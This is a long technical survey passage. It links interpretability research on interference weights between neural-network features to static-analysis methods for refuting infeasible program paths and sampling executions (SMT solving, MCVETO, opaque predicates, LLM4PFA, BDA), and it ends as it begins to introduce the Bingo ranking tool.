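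A large overlap between two features causes the least error when they never occur together, and training tends to put large overlaps there. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that exclude each other, those features tended to interfere, and the interference tended to be negative. Features that usually occur together ended up perpendicular when there were enough dimensions. A large virtual weight between two features that are never active together can therefore result from efficient packing.

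In the extreme case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the virtual weight between them is −1, as large in magnitude as the weight from either feature to itself. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that setting negative values to zero makes this arrangement useful. As both features become rarer, a readout with this step recovers almost all of their variation, whereas any linear readout misses at least half.

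The same argument applies to t2. While t2 stays below its threshold, a slightly different weight from s would leave its activation at zero, so the loss creates no pressure to change the weight. If s pushed t2 over the threshold in the wrong contexts, the two would be active together, and training would reduce the weight if predictions got worse. This is only approximately true in a real transformer, because the threshold belongs to the transcoder and the original network's nonlinear steps are different. Some weights, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", also remain even though they raise the loss, presumably because removing them would disturb more useful weights that depend on the same vectors.

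Overlap between features that do occur together isn't always harmful either. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), strongly correlated features can be arranged so that each one's contribution to the other's readout reinforces the signal. If two features usually rise and fall together, each is evidence for the other, so this reinforcement is useful. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) therefore argues that interference depends on both the features' directions and how often the features are active. A measure based only on directions counts an overlap equally whether the two features often occur together or never do.

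### Interference weights in toy models

In a real network, nobody knows which weights should be there. Olah and colleagues avoided this problem by reinterpreting the toy network. Its task is to copy every input feature to the output, so the ideal weight is 1 between a feature and its own copy and 0 between any two different features. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, where W is the matrix that compresses the features.

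Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active on 2% of inputs. It has 100 weights that belong to the task and 9,900 that don't. If the 100 were all exactly 1, the formula above would give the others a typical size of at least 0.20. They stopped the training early because the result then looked more like what they had seen in a real model, the one-layer language model of *Towards Monosemanticity*. That 2023 Anthropic paper extracted features and examined their weights to the logits.

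They then trained a second network with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the sample of training data. Each point in their scatter plot shows one weight's values in the two networks. The real weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights were independent between the networks, so a pair of features with a large weight in one might have a small or negative weight in the other. One would expect this if real weights depend on the task and interference weights depend on how the features happened to be packed. Josh Batson had earlier made similar plots of logit weights from two language models.

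Comparing networks trained from different seeds does not reliably distinguish real weights from interference weights. When Olah and colleagues trained the toy networks for longer, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed. With other settings, however, both networks found the same packing, so their interference weights would agree too. Elhage and colleagues had raised a similar problem for neurons that respond to several unrelated features. They found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features share space, so two networks trained on the same data may arrange some features the same way.

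An analyst could handle the copying network by ignoring small weights, but that doesn't always work in real models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a feature for base64 text (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits) had real and interference weights of similar sizes. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues built a toy network that has to compute ReLU(Ax + v) from its input x. ReLU sets negative values to zero, A is a sparse random matrix, and every entry of v is −0.1. The network uses different matrices to compress the input and read out the result because A, unlike the identity matrix in the copying task, doesn't have to be symmetric.

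This network has 128 features in 16 dimensions. The features form eight blocks of 16, and only connections within a block can be real. About 10% of those are nonzero, so roughly 200 of the 16,384 weights are real. Each feature is active on 30% of inputs. Here the real and interference weights do overlap in size, so any cutoff that removes all the interference also removes part of the real circuit. But Olah and colleagues had some trouble finding suitable settings, and the pattern did not last when they trained the network to convergence. The example shows that overlapping sizes are possible, but not how common they are in a well-trained network.

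Olah and colleagues test this section's question most directly in an appendix, where they divide 200 features into two sets of 100. Each input activates two random features from one set and none from the other, so features from different sets are never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within each set, and some were very large and negative. This fits the account of training above, since a negative weight between features that are never active together doesn't increase the loss.

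Olah and colleagues call the note "very preliminary" and ask readers to treat its results like a colleague's early experiments described at a lab meeting. The networks are tiny, the features are known in advance, and the researchers chose some settings because those reproduced a pattern already seen in a language model. The results therefore show that superposition can produce that pattern, but other causes could produce it too.

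### Two definitions of an interference weight

It is obvious which weights are interference in the copying network. For other networks, Olah and colleagues consider the two definitions given earlier, one based on the gap between the observed and the ideal weight, the other on the weight's contribution to the loss. These can give different answers. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and training has shrunk it to 0.7 to make room for other features. The connection contains −0.3 of interference by the first definition, but it is a real weight by the second, because removing it would make the predictions worse. If the network lacks a connection that it would ideally have, the gap still counts as interference by the first definition, but there is no weight to remove to measure an effect on the loss.

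It is also unclear how to find the ideal weights of a trained language model. One could make every virtual weight a separate parameter and continue training, hoping that the interference would disappear because it no longer served a purpose. Olah and colleagues call this impractical and list several complications. The features are usually imperfect, so some interference may still be slightly useful, and training would need a small penalty to remove it. With the extra parameters, training might also change the features themselves or add connections that the original network never had, in which case the result would describe a better network instead of the one under study.

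The loss definition does not need an ideal, but it tests each weight while all the others stay in place. If two weights do the same job, removing either one might change little, although removing both would do damage.

Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight of a large model. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form up to 450 trillion pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features. They therefore also look at measures that take less computation, including ERA and TWERA, which combine virtual weights with coactivation statistics.

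### Unused weights in an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues counted the virtual weights between features that are never active together in a larger, 18-layer language model. They sampled 1,000 features, with equal numbers from each layer, from those that appeared in their attribution graphs for addition problems. They computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features, then checked about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data to see which pairs were ever active together. They called a weight "unused" if its two features never were.

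Most of the weights were small, and the smallest were very often unused, meaning they connected features that were never active on the same token. In many of the histogram's size ranges, fewer than 10% of the weights were used. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, the largest one in a million, were also unused.

The fact that small weights go unused means little by itself, because most features are rare. In the largest CLT for this model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features are active on a token. At that rate, an average feature would be active on about 1,300 of the 150 million tokens, and we would expect two unrelated features of that frequency to be active together about 0.01 times. The weights between nearly all unrelated pairs would therefore go unused, whatever their values. The sampled features are probably more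 common than average, since they were all active on a narrow set of prompts, but the same problem applies when the features they connect to are rarer.

The large positive weights are more informative. Each time the source is active, such a weight pushes the target strongly towards activating too. If the connection had a regular function, the two features should be active together far more often than unrelated features are, but the target was inactive every time the source was active.

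Ameisen and colleagues still say the result only suggests interference, because their sample may have missed the tokens on which these connections matter. For example, if a target needs input from two sources at once and one of them is very rare, a real connection could go unused in 150 million tokens.

Negative weights are ambiguous for another reason. Many of the large ones were unused, but a strong negative weight can itself keep the target feature inactive. A feature for French text, for example, might suppress a feature for English spelling so that the two are never active together. Zero coactivation is therefore not enough to tell whether a negative weight does nothing or suppresses its target completely.

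The count also covers only the direct route at a single token. A source feature might influence the same target through attention when the two are active on different tokens, and the pair would still count as unused. The count did not measure whether removing any of these weights would change the model's predictions. Turner and Batson, who co-wrote both papers, acknowledge in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the earlier work had suggested these were interference weights "without further evidence".

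## Can a spurious dependency be proved impossible?

For the eax/ebx program, the proof is short. An analyzer takes path A, which loads the secret and then sends ebx, and works backwards from the send. It starts with the condition "true", which every state satisfies. When it steps back over a branch, it adds the outcome the path requires to the condition. When it steps back over an assignment, it replaces the register in the condition with the value being assigned.

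| Step back over | Condition that must hold before this step |
|---|---|
| line 6, no jump | eax = 0 |
| line 4, ebx becomes the secret | eax = 0 |
| line 3, no jump | eax ≠ 0 and eax = 0 |
| line 1, ebx becomes 0 | eax ≠ 0 and eax = 0 |

The last row is the *weakest precondition* of the path. The program follows the path to the end exactly when its starting state satisfies this condition. The analyzer passes the condition to an *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories), a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The formula may involve integers, arrays or fixed-size machine words. For path C, the solver returns eax = 0. For path A, it returns *unsatisfiable*, which rules out all 4.3 billion possible values of eax at once.

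In these nine lines, path A is the only route from the load to the send. If 20 unrelated two-way branches came first, more than a million routes would contain path A. Refuting them one at a time would take too long, so practical methods search for the part of a refuted path that causes the contradiction.

### Removing many paths with one refutation

The contradiction in path A involves only the outcomes at lines 3 and 6. Pathade and Khedker work with *minimal infeasible path segments*. No execution contains such a segment, so any path that includes one is infeasible, but every shorter piece of the segment occurs in some execution. The example has two such segments. In segment P, the program jumps at neither line 3 nor line 6, and in segment Q, it jumps at both.

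The method is an ordinary data-flow analysis with labels. Each fact carries a label that lists the segments it is travelling along. Where paths join, the analyzer merges only facts with the same label. When a fact reaches the last edge of a segment on its label, the analyzer deletes the fact.

| Place in the program | Possible sources of ebx |
|---|---|
| after line 4 | line 4 (on P) |
| on the jump from line 3 | line 1 (on Q) |
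| line 5, where the paths join | line 4 (on P), line 1 (on Q) |
| line 7 | line 1 |
| on the jump from line 6 | line 4 |

As the analyzer carries the two facts toward line 7, it drops the fact about line 4 when that fact completes segment P. The fact about line 1 leaves segment Q without completing it, so the analyzer removes its label but keeps the fact. The analyzer thus eliminates the false leak without listing the four paths.

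A label has to be a set of segments because segments can overlap. In one of Pathade and Khedker's examples, the value 0 for a variable travels along two segments that begin with the same edges and end at different branches. If the analyzer kept a separate copy of this value for each segment, it would delete the first copy at the end of the first segment, but the second copy would remain and put the impossible value back. With a single copy labelled with both segments, the analyzer deletes the value at whichever end it reaches.

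With k segments there are 2^k possible labels, but Pathade and Khedker prove that at most k of them carry any information at a given point. Their analysis took 2.9 times as long as the ordinary one on average and handled programs of 150,000 lines. It never drops a fact that a feasible path could carry, as long as the segments it receives are infeasible. It can't find segments itself and accepts only those without cycles, but one search for segments serves every data-flow analysis of the same program.

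In *SMT-Based False Positive Elimination in Static Program Analysis* (2012), Junker, Huuck and colleagues search for segments only when there is a warning to check. They added a solver to Goanna, a bug-finding tool for C and C++ source code. In their example, a program allocates memory and then counts x down from 10 in a loop. It uses the memory in every round and frees it when x is 1. Goanna warns that the program may use the memory after freeing it, because the graph contains a path that frees it in the first round and uses it in the second.

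The solver rejects this path and can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the conditions that is contradictory on its own. Here the core is the assignment x = 10 and the test x = 1. Goanna uses the stretch of path between them to build an *observer automaton*, a small state machine that runs alongside the control-flow graph. The automaton advances one state each time a path takes the next edge of the stretch, and it resets if the path leaves the stretch. Goanna ignores any path that brings the automaton to its final state.

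Goanna then repeats the search and may find a path that frees the memory in the loop's last iteration and uses it in the next. The solver rejects this path too, because x is 0 by then and the loop has ended. With a second observer added, no path to the warning remains. In most real cases, the procedure stopped after two or three rounds, either because it had removed the warning or because the solver couldn't reject the path.

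This removed 48 of 98 path-dependent warnings on the network analyzer Wireshark and 38 of 75 on the mail server Dovecot. Junker and colleagues checked the 86 removed warnings by hand and found that all were false alarms. The procedure took 15% of the running time for Wireshark and about 30% for Dovecot. Most of that time went to the repeated searches, and only about a tenth to the solver. Other false alarms remained, some because the tool had too little information about called functions and some because it reached its limit of 20 rounds.

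A refutation can be wrong if the formula doesn't match the program's behavior. Junker and colleagues assume that a called function changes only memory to which it receives a pointer. If a function changes a global variable instead, the solver may reject a path that the program can take, and the analysis would then drop a real bug from its list. They also let the solver use ordinary integers, for which x > 0 and x + 1 < 0 contradict each other. A 32-bit register that contains 2,147,483,647 satisfies both, because adding 1 wraps it round to a negative number. Solvers can reason about machine words exactly, but this may take longer.

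### Starting without a control-flow graph

Both methods need a control-flow graph, and a complete one may not be available for a stripped binary. *Directed Proof Generation for Machine Code* (Thakur, Lim and colleagues, 2010) describes MCVETO, which starts with a graph of two nodes. One node represents a target location that the program should never reach, and the other represents every other location. The graph allows any instruction to lead anywhere.

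MCVETO runs the program on a random input and generalizes the trace into a second graph. It merges all visits to the same address into one node. For every branch direction the run didn't take, it adds an edge to a catch-all node from which anything might follow. This second graph still includes everything the program can do, so MCVETO can safely keep only the routes that appear in both graphs. After one run of the eax/ebx program, for example, no remaining route goes straight from line 1 to line 7, because the run has shown which instruction comes after line 1.

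Unlike the observers, *trace generalization* starts from a path that the program followed, and it removes families of impossible paths without calling a solver. MCVETO needs the solver only at a frontier, an edge from a state that some run has reached to one that no run has reached. It checks whether any input follows the same path up to this edge and then crosses it. If so, MCVETO runs the program on that input. If not, it splits the node before the edge into two groups of states and disconnects the group that cannot cross from the edge.

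To check for the leak, an analyst could add a flag that line 4 sets, and a target that the program reaches only if the flag is set at line 7. MCVETO would split line 6 into states with eax = 0 and states with eax ≠ 0. It would then work backwards in the same way until its graph had no route to the target, and this final graph would prove that the program can't reach the target.

MCVETO doesn't assume that return addresses stay intact, so it can handle programs like the earlier example, in which a loop overwrites its own return address. It either proves that every return goes back to the matching call or produces an input for which one does not. But such proofs are slow. Although 26 of the 29 test programs had fewer than 200 instructions, five tests exceeded the 20-minute limit. A proof about a 21-instruction program that modifies its own code took 16 minutes.

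### Infeasible paths and running time

Engineers who build control systems for aircraft or cars need an upper limit on how long each task can take. Static analyzers compute this *worst-case execution time* from the slowest path through the binary. If that path is infeasible, the limit is too high and the engineers may have to pay for faster hardware than they need.

In *Using SMT Solving for the Lookup of Infeasible Paths in Binary Programs*, Ruiz and Cassé (2015) analysed ARM binaries. Their tool keeps a list of conditions for each path, such as "r4 = r0", and updates it with every instruction. After each block, a solver checks whether the conditions contradict each other. If they do, the tool uses the unsatisfiable core to find the few edges responsible. On fft1, their largest benchmark, this reduced 815 infeasible paths to 25 short ones averaging 2.84 edges, and the analysis took 37 minutes.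 Across the benchmarks, the solver accounted for most of the computing time.

The tool merges its lists at the start of every loop and keeps only the conditions that all the paths share. Ruiz and Cassé think the tool misses infeasible paths mainly because this merging is too crude. *Working around Loops for Infeasible Path Detection in Binary Programs* (Ruiz, Cassé and de Michiel, 2017) therefore treats loops differently. In its example, a loop starts with x = 0 and y = 0 and adds 1 to x and 2 to y in each round. After the loop, the program calls a slow routine if 2x = y + a, and calls it again if a is not divisible by 4.

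The new analysis computes the effect of one round and extends it to any number of rounds. After I rounds, x is I and y is 2I, so 2x always equals y. The first call therefore requires a = 0, and since 0 is divisible by 4, no input leads to both calls. If the routine takes up most of the running time, this nearly halves the limit. The extension works for variables that change by a constant amount per round. When an instruction writes to an unknown address, the tool may have to discard all its information about memory.

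The benefit varied widely. The estimated limit fell by 42% and 31% for two tasks in the flight software of a satellite instrument, but by less than 0.2% for the other tasks in that software and by at most 2.6% for a set of autopilot programs. The number of refuted paths was a poor predictor of the benefit. In one benchmark the tool found 1,040 infeasible paths and the limit stayed the same, while in another it found 50 and the limit fell by 27%. A refutation lowers the limit only if it rules out the path that the analyzer identified as the slowest.

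### Opaque predicates

Programmers sometimes put infeasible paths into a binary on purpose. One way is to use an *opaque predicate*, a test that seems to have two possible outcomes but always has the same one. Writers of malware and copy-protected software use such tests to lure analysts into junk code. *Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes* (David, Bardin and Marion, 2016) gives the example of a program that jumps if 7y² − 1 = x². The program never jumps, because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, while 7y² − 1 leaves 2 or 3. This still holds when the arithmetic wraps around at 32 bits, because 2³² is a multiple of 4. An analyzer that misses this adds the junk code and all its dependencies to its graph.

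Their method records a run of the program. For each branch direction the run did not take, it goes back k instructions from the branch and collects the conditions for taking that direction. It treats all values from before that point as unknown. If the solver finds a contradiction, nothing that happened earlier could remove it, so the method reports the direction as infeasible. If the solver finds a solution, the method reports "unknown", because the direction may still be infeasible for a reason further back.

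The bound k cut the analysis of a 115,000-instruction trace from nearly 18 hours to about four minutes. Without the bound, symbolic execution used the condition of the whole path, timed out on 2,460 branches, and judged 7,749 branch directions infeasible. The bounded method reported 54 infeasible directions. Most of the 7,749 were presumably infeasible only on that one path, since truly dead branches are rare in normal code.

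David and colleagues then tested the method on 100 ordinary programs and 100 disguised ones in which they knew the position of every opaque predicate.

| k | Opaque predicates missed (of 5,556) | Ordinary branches wrongly reported (of 5,183) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,653 | 30 |
| 8 | 995 | 196 |
| 16 | 0 | 372 |
| 50 | 12 | 725 |

At k = 16, the method found every opaque predicate, 6.3% of its reports were wrong, and the average query took 0.018 seconds. At k = 50, some queries exceeded the five-second limit and counted as "unknown".

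A contradiction found by a solver can be wrong because the method only goes back along routes that appear in the recorded run. Suppose the eax/ebx program runs once with eax = 5. The run gets to line 5 through line 4, so the method misses the jump from line 3. If it goes back from line 6 as far as line 3, it finds "eax ≠ 0 and eax = 0" and reports that the program can never reach line 7, although the program does reach it when eax = 0. A smaller k would have given "unknown", which fits the table, where the number of wrong reports grows with k.

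The method also worked on real disguised software. It reported 420 opaque predicates in programs processed by 32 *packers*, which compress or encrypt a program and restore it when it runs. David and colleagues checked some of the packer results by hand and found no mistakes. In the malware X-Tunnel, the method let them discard almost half of the instructions in the functions they recovered.

### Letting a language model write the constraints

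In large programs, the conditions that rule out a path often lie in several functions, and encoding all of them for a solver takes a lot of work. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives part of this work to a language model. In one example from the Linux kernel, an analyzer warns that the program may use a null pointer. The program sets two flags to true only if the pointer is not null, and later uses the pointer only if both flags are true. The warning is therefore false, but the relevant lines are scattered among many others.

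Their system, LLM4PFA, follows the function calls from where the null value may arise to where the program uses it. In each function, it picks out the conditions that determine whether execution can continue. A language model then estimates the possible values of the variables in these conditions, and it can retrieve the code of other functions if needed. It translates the result into a script for the solver Z3. If Z3 finds a contradiction, the system dismisses the warning.

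Du and colleagues tested this on 364 warnings from three widely used analyzers about the C and C++ source code of the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the media library Libav. Two people labelled each warning and found 45 real bugs. Using GPT-4o mini, LLM4PFA dismissed 72% of the false warnings about null pointers, 86% of those about buffer overflows and 96% of those about memory used after it was freed. It also dismissed three of the real bugs. All 45 were null-pointer bugs, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would dismiss real bugs of the other two kinds. Of the remaining null-pointer warnings, 64% were false.

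A contradiction here proves something only about the script, which may not match the program. LLM4PFA dismissed one real kernel bug because it had extracted the wrong conditions. A simpler version, which translated all the conditions at once, kept the warning, but only because the solver failed on its script. That version dismissed 30% of the false warnings from one analyzer, compared with 71% for the full system. The language models tested all date from 2024, so current models may do considerably better, but the solver still can't check whether the script matches the program.

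### Proving that two features are never active together

A similar question arises for two features in a neural network. A feature with a ReLU is active if e · x + b > 0, where x is its input vector, e is its encoder and b is a constant. The vectors that activate it form a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary. If two features have the same input vector, they are both active wherever their half-spaces overlap. To prove that they are never active together, one has to show that the network can't produce any vector in the overlap.

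If x could be any vector, such proofs would almost never exist, because two half-spaces always overlap unless their encoders point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose we know that x has a length of at most R. If both encoders have length 1, both features have the threshold θ, and the angle between the encoders is φ, then the vector that best activates both features lies halfway between the encoders and gives each feature an input of R cos(φ/2). The features therefore exclude each other only if R cos(φ/2) ≤ θ. For R = 10 and θ = 1, the angle has to be at least 169 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so the limit on length rules out hardly any pairs.

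In the earlier two-dimensional example, a source s and a target t2 were never active together, because another feature, u, always accompanied s and cancelled about half of its effect. A solver given only the weights would find that s and t2 can be active together, since setting s to 1 and u to 0 gives t2 an input of 0.9, above its threshold of 0.5. The proof works only if we add the constraint that u is at least 0.91 whenever s is 1. That constraint depends on the earlier layers and the possible texts, not on these weights, so it would need its own proof.

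Researchers who verify neural networks do prove such facts on a smaller scale. A typical task is to show that no slight change to a certain image can change the network's label for it. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the calculation is linear and easy to check. But n undecided ReLUs have 2^n combinations of states, just as n branches in a row have 2^n combinations of outcomes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

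Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, shorten the search by looking for dependencies between ReLU states, such as "if this unit is active, that one is not". For example, suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1, and one unit receives x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 while another receives 0.8x₂ − x₁. Each can be positive, but their sum, −0.3 − 0.2x₂, is always negative, so they can't both be positive. This proves that the two units are never active together, which rules out a quarter of all combinations of states in the network, much as one infeasible segment rules out every path that contains it.

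Botoeva and colleagues tested their verifier on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance and on image classifiers. A later verifier, α,β-CROWN, can handle convolutional networks with millions of parameters, according to its developers. Such results usually apply to a small neighbourhood of one image, where most ReLUs cannot change state. A proof for one neighbourhood doesn't show that two units exclude each other on all images.

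### The parallelogram constraint

*Circuit Tracing* does contain one proof about which inputs can activate a feature. It concerns features that respond to addition problems. If such a feature is active on x + y and on z + w, it must also be active on x + w or on z + y. This holds if each of the two numbers makes its own contribution to the feature's input, whatever the other number is. Write g for the contribution of the first number, h for that of the second and θ for the threshold. Then

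g(x) + h(y) > θ and g(z) + h(w) > θ.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging the terms gives

[g(x) + h(w)] + [g(z) + h(y)] > 2θ,

so at least one of the brackets is greater than θ.

A feature of this kind therefore can't detect that a sum is 9. If it is active on 3 + 6 and 5 + 4, it must also be active on 3 + 4 or 5 + 6, neither of which equals 9. This constraint need not hold for features in later layers, because their inputs include the results of earlier nonlinear steps, which may already combine the two numbers.

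The constraint relates one feature's activity across four prompts, whereas coactivation involves two features on one prompt. The constraint can still show that two features must sometimes be active together. Suppose the first is active on 3 + 6 and 5 + 4, and the second is active on both 3 + 4 and 5 + 6. The first must then also be active on at least one of the second's two prompts, so the features are active together there. But the constraint gives no way to prove that two features are never active together.

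### Why this fails for large language models

Nobody has a proof of mutual exclusion for the learned features of a large language model, except perhaps in trivial cases. If a feature reads the residual stream before the first attention layer, its input depends only on the current token and possibly its position. One could determine whether any two such features are mutually exclusive by going through the vocabulary. After the first attention layer, the input also depends on the earlier tokens. Even with a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens, there are about 10³⁶ texts of ten tokens, which is too many to check one by one.

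A verifier would have to replace this huge set of texts with a simpler over-approximation of the vectors they produce. Attention and normalisation make tight bounds hard to compute, and errors can build up from layer to layer, as they do when VSA adds strided intervals. The solver might then find a vector that activates both features even though no text produces it. The proof would fail for the same reason a program analyzer can't refute a path when its approximation of memory is too loose.

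There are also too many pairs to check. Even if each query took only 0.018 seconds, as for short stretches of machine code, checking the 450 trillion pairs in the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take more than 250,000 years of computing time. One could check only the pairs with the largest virtual weights, but each query would probably be much harder than one for a stretch of 16 instructions.

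Researchers usually want to know whether two features can be active together on realistic text, but nobody has a formula for realistic text that a solver could use. Without one, even a perfect verifier might report that two features can coincide because both are active on some meaningless string of tokens, although they never coincide in ordinary writing. Researchers therefore count how often features are active together in a sample of text.

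## How do recorded or sampled executions help to sort an analyzer's reports?

Most of an analyzer's reports come without a proof that they are false, so an analyst with hundreds of them has to decide which to check first. It helps to know how often a dependency occurs, or how likely it is to be real. The evidence can come from counts recorded while the program runs on test inputs, or from paths a tool picks at random and simulates.

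### Branch counts and path counts

Ordinary data-flow analysis computes which facts may hold at each point in a program. In 1996, G. Ramalingam proposed *data-flow frequency analysis*, which computes how often they hold. It starts from the frequency of each branch outcome, multiplies the frequencies along each path, and adds the products where ordinary analysis would take the meet.

Suppose someone runs the eax/ebx program 100 times, and eax is nonzero in 30 runs and zero in the other 70. The secret gets into ebx in 30 runs, and 70% of all runs continue from line 6 to the send. An analysis that uses only these branch frequencies multiplies 30 by 0.7 and estimates that the program leaks the secret in 21 runs.

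| Path | Loads the secret? | Sends ebx? | Estimate from branch counts | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 21 | 0 |
| B | yes | no | 9 | 30 |
| C | no | yes | 49 | 70 |
| D | no | no | 21 | 0 |

The branch counts are consistent with any number of leaks from 0 to 30, so better arithmetic would not fix this problem. If one run had followed path A instead of B, and another had followed D instead of C, every branch would still have the same counts.

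A *path profile* counts how often each whole path is executed, so its count for path A is zero. In *Improving Data-flow Analysis with Path Profiles* (1998), Ammons and Larus used such profiles to give the most frequently executed paths their own copies in the control-flow graph, so that facts on these paths no longer merge with facts from other paths. On a separate copy of path C, an analyzer would find that ebx is always 0 at the send. Path A would remain in the rest of the graph, because a count of zero doesn't prove that a path is infeasible. For example, a path that the program takes once in a thousand runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

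Path profiles also split long executions into pieces. The usual kind, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, covers one function at a time and starts a new path whenever a loop repeats. If lines 2 to 4 were in one function and lines 5 to 8 in another, the profile would count the two halves separately, and an estimate that combined the two counts would again give the leak a positive frequency. In a neural network, the nearest equivalent of a path count is how often two features are active together, which is the kind of statistic TWERA uses.

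### Sampling paths through a binary

Recording a profile requires inputs that exercise the program, and malware analysts often have none. Zhang and colleagues designed BDA for such cases. It analyzes stripped binaries without running them. It randomly picks complete paths through the control-flow graph, simulates the instructions along each path and records which memory addresses they read and write.

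The simplest way to pick a path is to toss a coin at every branch, but this favours short paths. In one example, a function writes to an array, makes five checks, each of which may end the function early, and then reads from the array, so it has six paths. Coin tosses select the path that ends at the first check half of the time, and the path that reaches the read only once in 32 times. Real programs have similar structures. The word-processing program on which VSA did so badly has a lot of error-handling code near the start, and paths picked by coin toss tend not to get past it.

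BDA therefore counts the paths that lie ahead and weights each toss accordingly. Write W(n) for the number of paths from a point n to the end of its function:

- If n is a return, W(n) = 1.
- If n is a branch, W(n) is the sum of W over the points that can come next.
- If n is a call, W(n) is W at the start of the called function times W at the point after the call.

From a branch n, BDA goes to the next point m with probability W(m)/W(n). In the example, five of the six paths continue past the first check, so BDA continues with probability 5/6. At the later checks, the probabilities are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. The path that continues past all five checks has a probability equal to their product, 1/6, and each of the other five paths also has a probability of 1/6.

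Loops that depend on the input could make these counts infinite, so BDA limits how many times the loops in each function can repeat in total. If a simulation reveals a new destination for an indirect call, BDA adds it to the graph, recounts the paths and samples again. It also takes extra samples to cover branches that the main sampling missed. With 10,000 samples, BDA reached almost all the code in every test program. On average, it covered 554% more instructions than coin tossing did.

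### Simulating one path at a time

BDA follows a single path at a time, so it has no values to merge. It computes one value each time an instruction runs, and draws a random number when the program reads external input. Unlike VSA, it gives each allocated block of memory its own region. It also records the individual addresses it encounters instead of storing them as an interval, so it avoids the false dependency in the earlier example with offsets 0, 2 and 100.

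If the actual program were run on random inputs, it would often reject them for having the wrong format and stop early. BDA instead simulates the program, following the chosen path regardless of whether the input would have passed the program's checks.

BDA then pools the addresses from all samples. It carries them through the control-flow graph and merges them where paths join, so a write on one sampled path can supply a read on another. It doesn't compute new addresses at this stage, which avoids much of the precision loss in VSA. In the six-path example, suppose the two array positions are random numbers from 0 to 99. The chance that a single sample takes the long path and draws two equal positions is 1 in 600. Pooling lets BDA compare positions from different samples, and Zhang and colleagues put its chance of finding the dependency with 60 samples at 99.74%.

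None of this removes infeasible paths. BDA follows the actual outcome of a branch only if the branch controls a loop and does not depend on external input. BDA looks for dependencies through memory, so it would apply to the eax/ebx program if the secret were kept in memory instead of ebx. Each of the four paths would then have a probability of 1/4, so about a quarter of the samples would follow path A and produce the false leak. Even if BDA discarded those samples, the pooling step would still join the load on path B to the send on path C.

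In the compression program gzip, for example, two unrelated pointers never receive an address on some infeasible paths, so both remain null. A write through one then appears to supply the value read through the other. BDA thus removes many of the errors caused by imprecise addresses but leaves most of those caused by infeasible paths.

### What BDA's miss rate measures

Zhang and colleagues tested BDA on stripped binaries of the 12 integer programs in SPEC 2000 and compared it with Alto, an older binary analyzer that treats any address loaded from memory as unknown. On the 11 programs that Alto could finish, BDA reported 75 times fewer dependencies on average, with ratios for individual programs ranging from 19 to 177. BDA's total across all 11 was 44 times smaller than Alto's.

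The sixfold reduction relative to VSA mentioned earlier comes from one program, mcf, because the VSA implementation tested exceeded the 12-hour limit on all the others. On mcf, VSA reported 23,068 dependencies and BDA reported 3,347, so the reduction was closer to sevenfold.

BDA's evaluation compared its results with the memory dependencies recorded while the programs ran on the benchmark's own inputs. On average, BDA missed 0.19% of the recorded dependencies, mostly because of loops. In gzip, for example, one function puts a fixed prefix and a message into a buffer and then reads the buffer byte by byte. BDA repeats this loop only a few times, so it simulates the reads of the prefix but never reaches the message.

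This figure covers only dependencies that occurred in the test runs. The test inputs executed 81% of the code, so it gives no information about the other 19%, or about rare dependencies in code that did run. Rare dependencies are probably harder for BDA to find. If a fraction k of all paths carries a dependency, the chance that N samples include at least one of those paths is about

1 − (1 − k)^N.

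With 10,000 samples, the chance that BDA samples at least one path with a given dependency is 99.3% if k = 0.0005, but less than 10% if k = 0.00001. Here k is the fraction of all the paths BDA can sample, including infeasible ones, that carry the dependency. It can therefore be very small for a real dependency that only a few feasible paths carry. The dependencies that occur on ordinary test inputs probably tend to lie on many paths, so they may be an easy test for BDA.

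The 0.19% also doesn't measure how many of BDA's reports are false. On average, BDA reported 1.13 million dependencies per program, while the test runs produced about 17,000. Some of the rest may be spurious, and some may occur only on other inputs. As a rough check, Zhang and colleagues used type information from the compiler to compare the data types at the two ends of each dependency. If one instruction writes an integer and another reads text, the second is unlikely to be reading what the first wrote. The types didn't match for an average of 51% of BDA's dependencies and 65% of Alto's. So about half of the dependencies BDA reports for a typical program are probably spurious, and the true share may be higher, because unrelated instructions can easily use the same type.

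Such a report can still be more useful than a recorded run. On 12 malware samples, BDA found an average of 108 library calls with their arguments, compared with 25 for Cuckoo, which runs malware in an isolated environment. One sample waits for a connection to its control server before doing anything else. The server was down, so Cuckoo never observed the code that executes files from a list of directories. BDA found this code because it doesn't have to wait for the server.

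### Turning derivations into probabilities

BDA doesn't rank its reports, so the user still has to choose which to check first. An analyzer often derives many false warnings from a single mistake, so if the user rejects one of them, that is evidence against the others. *User-Guided Program Reasoning using Bayesian Inference* (Raghothaman, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) presents Bingo, a tool that uses this evidence to rank warnings about Java programs and Android apps.

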